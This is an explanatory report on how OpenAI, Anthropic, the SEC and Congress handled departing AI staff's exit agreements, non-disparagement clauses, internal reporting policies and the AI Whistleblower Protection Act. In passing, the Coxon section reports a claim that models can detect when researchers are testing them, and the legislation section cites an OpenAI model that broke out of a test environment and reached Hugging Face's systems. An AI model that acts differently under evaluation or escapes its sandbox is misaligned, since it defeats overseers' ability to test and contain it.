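# How AI companies and US lawmakers responded to departing staff who spoke out, 2024–2026

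## What did OpenAI make departing staff sign, and how was it withdrawn?

Exit agreements, which companies ask departing employees to sign, became a public controversy in the AI industry in May 2024. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise it or else lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI gave up most of those terms within a week. The wider argument over what AI workers may say about their employers later involved OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the US securities regulator, Congress and the California legislature, and it continued through the end of 2026.

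### The basic terms

In an exit agreement, the company usually offers something the employee would not otherwise get, typically severance pay, and the employee gives up the right to sue over anything that happened during the job (a release of claims). Many companies also add limits on speech. A non-disclosure clause requires the employee to keep specified information secret, such as product plans and sometimes the agreement itself. A non-disparagement clause bars the employee from criticising the company, and it can cover true criticism based entirely on public information.

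Technology start-ups pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value. Employees earn it in stages, and the part already earned is "vested". At OpenAI, equity took the form of units in a holding company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed the units, a quarter of each grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. OpenAI staff often received most of their pay this way, as Vox explained in a second report on 22 May, and they tended to think of vested units as already theirs, like last month's salary. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so holders who wanted to sell had to wait for the company to arrange a sale, known as a tender offer.

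### OpenAI's General Release

In early 2024 an employee who resigned from OpenAI received a short letter and a contract headed "General Release". In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told anyone with vested units that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep those units. OpenAI could require this under section 7.5(c) of the 2023 holding-company agreement, which reduced a departing employee's units to zero if no release arrived in that time.

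Section 7.5(c) mentions only a release of claims, but it makes the release's "form and substance" subject to the company's approval. The contract OpenAI supplied contained much more than a release.

Under paragraph 1, the employee kept their already vested units in return for signing. In paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, the employee agreed to "refrain from communicating any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, staff or investors, if the manner of the statement was "reasonably calculated" to harm OpenAI's reputation. Disparaging remarks, unlike defamation and libel, can be true. The clause had no end date, which is why Piper described it as a lifelong ban. It made exceptions for court orders, legal duties and rights that no contract can waive, such as workers' right to act together under federal labour law.

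Paragraph 10, the non-disclosure clause, required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. The wording is slightly narrower, since it covers the "terms" and the settlement amount. But the promise not to criticise was one of those terms, so a former employee could hardly explain their silence without breaking the contract. Outsiders therefore had no way to tell whether a former employee was content or had signed away the right to complain.

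Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could recover the equity if it proved a breach, along with damages and legal fees. Employees could therefore lose their equity by refusing to sign, or by signing and later speaking out. The letter gave them 60 days to sign, but paragraph 24 made the General Release void unless they signed within seven.

The holding-company agreement gave OpenAI other ways to pressure former employees. Section 7.9 let the company's manager, an OpenAI entity, decide who could take part in a tender offer. Section 7.8(g) let the company buy out a former employee at any time for "Fair Market Value". Section 7.5(d) let it cancel even vested units after removing a holder on certain grounds. The broadest ground was a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. Vox described section 7.5(d) as covering any dismissed employee,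 which is broader than the text.

The number of people who signed is uncertain. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the end of May 2024, reports that more than 500 people may have signed and that the non-disparagement terms date back to at least 2017. The threat to equity came later. One person who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a non-profit, recalled in the comments that they had no equity.

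### The events of May 2024

The exit agreement stayed secret until Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign it. He left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). He expected to lose his units, which he found hard to value but put at about 85% of his family's net worth, at least. By refusing, he avoided new obligations, but the confidentiality promises he had made on joining still applied.

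Two much better-known people, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left on Tuesday 14 May, according to Getahun's Business Insider article *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist. He and Leike led the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future, far more capable AI systems safe. Sutskever's exit statement was warm. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", then explained on Friday 17 May that he thought OpenAI had drifted away from a culture of safety.

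Piper's first report, published the same day, offered a reason why former staff had been so quiet. OpenAI replied after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When asked whether it was, a spokesperson said, "This statement reflects reality."

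Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

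The second Vox report, on Wednesday 22 May, made both accounts harder to accept. The letter that told departing staff to sign or lose their units carried the signatures of Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the General Release, and Altman had signed the holding-company agreement, dated 10 April 2023. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

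Some of these signatures are weaker evidence than others that the signer knew what the document said. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of the holding-company agreement, so a busy executive could plausibly have signed without reading it. But the letter with Kwon's name on it is about two pages long and states the condition in one plain sentence.

Vox also reported that when one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the deadline was seven days. OpenAI told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Most people gave in. One who hired a lawyer and held out received different papers, which replaced the threat of cancellation with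 a warning that anyone who refused to sign would be excluded from future tender offers. By refusing, that employee would have kept the units but had no way to sell them, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never clawed back vested equity.

### What the 23 May memo released

On Thursday 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The promise applied both to those who had signed and to those who, like Kokotajlo, had not. In a public statement, the company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

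Set against the original documents, and with the emails that former staff later quoted, the withdrawal looks like this:

| Term | Position after 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units for refusing to sign | OpenAI promised never to do it |
| Non-disparagement clause | Lifted for former staff unless mutual; gone from new standard paperwork |
| Non-solicitation clause (a promise not to lure away staff or business) | Lifted, in the emails that former staff quoted |
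| Secrecy about the agreement itself | Unclear: some emails waived the whole agreement, others only the two clauses above |
| Confidentiality of company information | Still in force |
| Company's choice of who may join a tender offer | No commitment |
| Company's right to buy units back at "Fair Market Value" | No commitment |

In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. A senior person with a lawyer might negotiate one. OpenAI did not name anyone with such a clause. Piper, commenting under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, wrote that the group included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that it covered the original Anthropic departures and perhaps a handful of other senior people. If so, few people were still under the ban, but they were among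 those who knew OpenAI's leadership best.

Tender offers were the larger gap. Vox had asked whether OpenAI would exclude former employees from them. A spokesperson replied that in the past a former employee's new job had not affected their right to sell or the price they got, and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply covered people who join a competitor, but not those who refused to sign or who criticised the company. Former staff also wanted a commitment, and the spokesperson gave only an expectation. Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements, thought there might still be "additional avenues for retaliation", though he was optimistic that OpenAI would clean them up.

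### What former staff confirmed

At first, very few people said publicly that OpenAI had released them from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists only five. The post was meant to get others to speak, so that continued silence would be informative. It raised particular concern about former OpenAI staff who had moved into AI policy or AI safety testing, where the public relies on them to speak candidly about companies such as OpenAI.

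The replies show that the emails differed. One recipient learned that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another's email lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. A former employee then working at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar partial release and pointed out that the General Release allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so it was unclear what legal force an email from one side had. For the person who had been at OpenAI in 2017, the release had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning that it had existed. This person asked the personnel department for permission before saying anything, and OpenAI gave it.

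Piper was still confident that the withdrawal was real. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the memo told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but could get released by asking. This is one reporter's sample, but it is fairly persuasive because she was the obvious person for anyone OpenAI had left out to tell, and they could have told her anonymously. Most people had little reason to announce their release, and some did not want their names attached to the controversy.

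It is unclear how much the clause changed anyone's behaviour. The METR employee had always assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The employee thought other things did more to keep researchers quiet, including AI companies' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and ordinary confidentiality agreements. Those agreements already covered anything an employee learned on the inside, so imposing or lifting the non-disparagement clause affected only criticism based on public information.

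### Why whistleblower law gave little help

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at their employer. If the law treats the report as a protected disclosure, the employer may not retaliate by firing, demoting or otherwise punishing the person for making it.

Paragraph 5 of the General Release allowed the employee to file charges with any state or federal agency and to give it information, but the employee gave up any money that might result. Under paragraph 6, the employee also gave up existing legal claims over whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed. Restrictions of this sort were later the subject of a complaint to the US securities regulator.

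Even without the contract, the law would often not have protected an AI employee who raised a safety concern. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and in 2024 many of the dangers that worried AI staff broke no law. An employee might believe that a company was testing its models too little, or moving faster than its own researchers thought wise. Unless a rule set a standard for testing or speed, an agency had no violation to investigate, and an employee who went to a journalist instead had little protection. Kokotajlo's one specific public allegation at the time was of this type. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, and it is not obvious which law this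 would have broken if it were true.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former AI company employees made the same argument in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. They wrote that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and only weak duties to share it with governments. Until effective oversight exists, they argued, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but "broad confidentiality agreements" stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

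Time reported that eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name as former employees. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two other former employees. The remaining signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

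The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and do not punish such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit".
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take such concerns to the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
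4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding for a company because it would excuse breaches of confidentiality, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should raise concerns through an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

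OpenAI had met much of the first request in its memo of 23 May, twelve days before the letter, but not the part about vested benefits, which is broad enough to cover exclusion from a tender offer. The memo did not address the other three requests. Platformer judged that readers hoping for dramatic revelations from the group would be disappointed. It noted that the letter gave a possible reason, which was that the signatories were still under agreements that forbade them to say more.

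## What did Anthropic disclose, and how have both companies' new rules held up?

In early July 2024, about six weeks after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic acknowledged that it too had asked some departing staff not to criticise it. Anthropic, which had a reputation as the more cautious company, had begun to change its contracts on its own initiative, but it told the public only after someone accused it on LessWrong.

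### The exchange on LessWrong

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, made the accusation based on private information. He wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to say anything bad about the company or tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the damage to public debate was similar.

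Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied from a new account, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was the company's official position. In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had later decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose that, and Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". He added that the company would not enforce the clause against signatories who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic.

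Habryka objected to the word "unclear" because the agreements he knew about expressly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement clause. McCandlish's description looked to him like "a straightforward lie".

The wording of one contract supports Habryka. Neel Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, and published the clauses in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* after the company released him from them. Both sides had agreed to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Nanda found this wording unambiguous, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about the contract. So when Nanda signed the June "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to give up such clauses, he was still bound by one and could not mention it.

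McCandlish made a partial concession in his second comment: "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, whatever the earlier secrecy terms, but that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Habryka asked him to confirm plainly that such agreements had existed, and McCandlish did not reply.

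Former staff could now disclose that they had signed non-disparagement agreements, and they could criticise Anthropic over safety. McCandlish did not make clear whether they could also criticise it on other subjects, such as its lobbying. Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the agreements in those cases. He got no general answer, but the company released him from his whole agreement when he requested it. Anthropic also differed from OpenAI in how it treated mutual clauses, in which the company and the employee each promise not to disparage the other. OpenAI had continued to hold former staff to such clauses. Anthropic said only that it would keep its own promise, and nothing in McCandlish's wording stopped those former staff from raising safety concerns.

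### How the stakes compared with OpenAI's

Anthropic put much less pressure on Nanda than OpenAI did on its departing staff. OpenAI had given people seven days to sign and threatened to take away pay they had already earned. Anthropic offered Nanda cash as part of the agreement, and he had no equity to lose. It also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to parts of the contract other than the non-disparagement clause. That clause left him free to report crimes and regulatory breaches, and to make disclosures protected by British whistleblower law. Even so, Nanda later felt that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered turning the agreement down.

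Anthropic's defenders pointed out that severance deals often contain these terms. One participant in the thread had obtained two template letters for a start-up, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. This person explained that employers pay severance partly to avoid lawsuits and public quarrels over dismissals, in which they often cannot give their side without legal risk. They keep the terms secret so that other staff do not demand the same money. An employee who would rather talk can decline and forgo a few weeks' or months' extra pay. Two templates are weak evidence of how common the clauses are, but they are consistent with McCandlish's description of the terms as standard.

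This is a better defence of the non-disparagement clause than of the secrecy, because a company can keep the size of a payment confidential and still let the recipient say, "I have agreed not to criticise them." Another participant asked why Anthropic had not spoken up in May, when the news about OpenAI broke.

The number of people who signed is unknown. Habryka asked whether Anthropic had offered the agreements to people who resigned as well as those it dismissed, and McCandlish did not say. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, and one employee who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said they received no such agreement.

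### The written rules for reporting concerns

Both companies have since published rules for staff who want to report a problem. OpenAI did so first, in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to do so. Both had anonymous reporting channels before they published these rules. OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before the Vox report, and Anthropic had a channel by that July.

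OpenAI (2026) set out its current rules in a Raising Concerns Policy dated 12 January. Anthropic's main commitments are in section 4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Anthropic staff |
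| About what | Misconduct of any kind, and AI safety concerns | Possible breaches of the RSP |
| To whom | Managers, personnel, legal or compliance staff, or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| Anonymously? | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes |
| Retaliation | Forbidden against anyone who reports in good faith, internally or to government | Promise to protect people who report |
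| Public criticism | No promise, beyond the exceptions in EU law | No non-disparagement clause may prevent people from raising safety concerns |

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. When someone reports misconduct, mainly breaches of law or company policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern goes to the compliance team, which consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The team can pass the concern up as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. An employee who thinks OpenAI is releasing a model with too little testing can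 therefore get the objection heard, but gets no independent ruling on whether the objection is right. Deliberate breaches of OpenAI's own safety policies count as misconduct, so OpenAI does investigate those.

OpenAI shares the name of someone who reports a concern only with people who need to know it, and says it has no access to data that would identify anyone who uses the Integrity Line anonymously. Staff may also go to any government body, including Congress, without telling the company first. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already allowed them to approach agencies that enforce the law. The January version adds California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and tells staff they can report breaches of it to the state's attorney general.

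This permission does not extend to journalists or private organisations. The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" among its examples of misconduct. EU law protects some disclosures to the media, such as when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent, and OpenAI repeats those exceptions in an appendix. The EU protections also cover former employees, but OpenAI's general definition of its personnel does not mention them.

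Anthropic's channel was narrower at first. In the July 2024 thread, an employee explained that staff could report anonymously through a third-party website, even after leaving the company, and would get a password for following up. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and was then McCandlish himself. Staff could instead reach the board through Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other participants in the thread wanted a recipient from outside the family. The version of the policy in force in May 2025 still described the process as a way to notify the officer.

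The 2026 version lets staff choose who receives a report, and the choices must include a board member when the report concerns the officer. The wording does not require that board member to be independent of the chief executive. Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and to update the board each quarter, even if it has substantiated none. In March, Anthropic (2026) also posted a revision of its separate policy on reporting and retaliation, which added more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

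The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that advises AI workers on raising concerns, called Anthropic's published policy "partial" because it dealt only with breaches of the RSP, and wanted to know how it fitted with the company's other internal policies. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic lists two further channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. It describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

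Anthropic also writes the RSP, and so decides what counts as a breach. It rewrote the document completely in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The July revision changed who sees the full text of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its own models. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive it. Now the company must show it to at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share across a growing company. That is a reasonable security concern, but it means fewer people can compare the full evidence with the rules.

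Anthropic has the firmer written promise on public speech. It promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and anyone bound by a non-disparagement clause must be free to disclose that it exists. This makes McCandlish's 2024 assurances a standing rule, although Anthropic may still use clauses against other kinds of criticism. OpenAI said publicly in 2024 that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. That promise covered criticism of every kind, but the company's Raising Concerns Policy contains no equivalent. Both companies still expect staff to keep confidential information secret.

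Employees in the United States may be unable to enforce any of these promises. As AIWI notes, an internal policy creates no legal right unless its wording is explicit, and US technology companies typically employ people "at will", which lets them dismiss someone for almost any lawful reason. The group also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than nine in ten of the retaliation cases they examined against companies under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This suggests that using a company's own channel does not in itself protect an employee, though it does not prove that internal reporting is riskier, because many people complain internally before they go anywhere else.

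### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a large AI model. In his exit statement, he said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By the next evening the post had more than 115 million views.

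Reports disagree about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives three years. Stanciuc gave three years as the total for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told the news site Axios he had been at Anthropic for only four months. The last two accounts are consistent, so the figure in Fortune's headline probably includes his time at OpenAI.

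Coxon left Anthropic without equity because staff have to stay for six months before any vests, and he left two months short of that. Anthropic took back nothing he had already earned. He told Mills that, with no equity, he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he was criticising in the same post. Under the General Release of early 2024, a former OpenAI employee who criticised the company could have lost their equity.

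According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that the two companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried that a company under pressure might later "skip steps in the oversight process". He added that models can now detect when researchers are testing them.

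Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Hubinger had much the same fears as Coxon but was still working at Anthropic when he posted this.

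Coxon's post is the kind of speech that Anthropic's commitment on employee agreements covers, because he raised safety concerns in public. It did not test the reporting channel, because he alleged no breach of the RSP. Axios called him a whistleblower, but an agency would have found no violation in what he described. Hubinger has less written protection. In the RSP, Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people who report noncompliance, and its speech commitment limits only what it may put in a contract. A current employee who tells the public that the company has no plan therefore depends on its managers' tolerance. Both men gave opinions and general descriptions. Anthropic would find it harder to tolerate someone who published confidential evidence of a particular danger, and its rules do not commit it to doing so.

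### Talking to outside evaluators

OpenAI's rules would be harder to apply if the company dismissed a safety researcher over what they had told an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI promises to protect people who go to outside authorities, but it defines those authorities as government bodies, and METR is a private organisation. The rule against unauthorised disclosure to third parties would be more relevant. If the researcher's job included dealing with METR, OpenAI would have authorised some disclosure, and whether the researcher broke the rule would depend on whether they disclosed more than the company had allowed.

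OpenAI has legitimate reasons to enforce such a rule even against well-meaning staff, since an AI company holds secrets that could do damage if they leaked. But a company could also use the rule to punish researchers for being candid with an evaluator. The Raising Concerns Policy counts a dismissal as retaliation if the company fired the person for using their rights under the policy, or to discourage anyone from raising concerns in good faith. OpenAI's own staff investigate complaints of retaliation, and the policy provides no outside body to review their findings.

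The "Right to Warn" signatories tried to close this gap in 2024, when they asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a suitable independent organisation as well as with regulators. OpenAI now protects reports to regulators, but it has not promised the same for reports to an organisation like METR. Evaluators can learn a lot from frank conversations with a company's researchers, but the policy gives those researchers no guidance on how frank they may be.

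## What did the SEC complaint allege, and what has Congress done since?

In mid-2024, before OpenAI published its promise to protect staff who report to government, one or more of its own people anonymously filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares and other investments. They argued that OpenAI's contracts broke the SEC's rule against silencing people who want to talk to it.

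### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

After the financial crisis, Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which pays people whose information leads to a large enough penalty. The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 the following year to stop companies from using contracts to deter people from reporting. Under the rule, "no person may take any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. That includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, to prevent such contact.

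A contract's wording alone can violate Rule 21F-17. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of nobody the form had stopped from contacting the agency. OpenAI's assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity would therefore not have been a defense to a charge under the rule.

OpenAI was a private company, but the rule applies to any "person", and the SEC has used it against private companies. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its exit agreements. Those agreements allowed departing staff to file complaints with agencies but made them give up any award, as did OpenAI's General Release.

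The rule is much narrower in subject matter, protecting only communications about possible securities violations. Private companies can commit securities fraud by misleading investors, so an employee who thought OpenAI had exaggerated its safety testing to investors would have had something to report, but one who simply thought the testing was too short would not.

### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

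The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. The letter referred to a formal complaint "recently filed", according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post made it public on 13 July. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four allegations:

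- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained violations.
- Staff had to give up the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The General Release of early 2024 bears out the allegation about awards. It fits the allegation about consent less well, because it let signatories go to agencies without asking OpenAI. The consent allegation may concern other contracts, since the letter to Gensler also covered OpenAI's employment and non-disclosure agreements, which people sign while they still work there.

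Kohn asked the SEC to make OpenAI stop using the terms, tell current and former staff that the terms were void, and pay fines even for violations it had already corrected. The last request mattered because OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause in May. Neither OpenAI nor the SEC commented immediately. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that OpenAI has since said it fixed the agreements.

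No SEC investigation or penalty over the agreements appears to have become public by December 2026. This is weak evidence about what the agency did, because it usually keeps investigations confidential and does not have to announce when it closes one.

### Senator Grassley's questions

Whistleblowers also gave the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade. His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman with three questions and a deadline of 15 August:

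1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions, and could it supply the new versions?
2. How many requests had it received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and which had it allowed?
3. How many SEC investigations had it faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The second question was a good test of the consent allegation, because records of employees asking OpenAI for permission would show that the written requirement had affected what employees did. But Grassley was then the senior minority member of the Senate Budget Committee, so he could not compel an answer on his own. No full public answer to the three questions seems to exist.

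Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, also wrote to OpenAI, asking how it was meeting its public safety commitments (Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). They and Grassley were reacting partly to a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model. An OpenAI spokesperson had said, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process," but conceded that the launch was stressful for staff (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024)).

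Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, returned in a letter to Daniel Kokotajlo's allegation that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing without approval. They wrote that Microsoft first denied this and later reversed its denial. His claim therefore looks stronger than it did when he made it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsored the House companion, H.R. 3460. Unlike the SEC's rule, the bill would cover reports of serious dangers that break no law.

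The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no minimum company size and does not require the worker to have a safety role. The Senate text protects reports about two things:

- An **AI security vulnerability** is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The technology must be at or beyond the state of the art, so the theft of a leading company's unreleased model would qualify.
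- An **AI violation** is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The employee does not have to be right. A reasonable belief that the conduct falls within one of these definitions is enough.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the "substantial and specific danger" test the bill's defining feature. They point out that federal employees have worked under the same test for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current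 law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told a government body.

The word "specific" still excludes some warnings. A researcher who reported that a particular model could escape a particular test environment would have a good case, but a researcher who said the whole industry was moving too fast would have a much weaker one, even if that danger were greater.

#### Whom an employee may tell

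The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects people who testify in or assist official investigations. Reports within the company are protected if they go to a supervisor or to anyone there the employee reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem.

The list does not include journalists, the public or private organisations, so the bill would not protect a post on X, even if it accurately described an AI violation. The bill would protect an employee for reporting the same information to a senator, but the employer could still punish them for the post unless another law prohibited it.

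#### What happens after retaliation

An employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against someone for a protected report. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment", which could matter a great deal at companies that pay in equity. If OpenAI excluded a former employee from a tender offer because they had spoken to Congress, the former employee could argue that this was retaliation.

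A worker who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor within 90 days, under procedures that Congress wrote for airline employees. The worker would have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the Labor Department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

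The burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. Under the bill, if she could show that her objections were protected reports and contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its stated reason to the higher standard.

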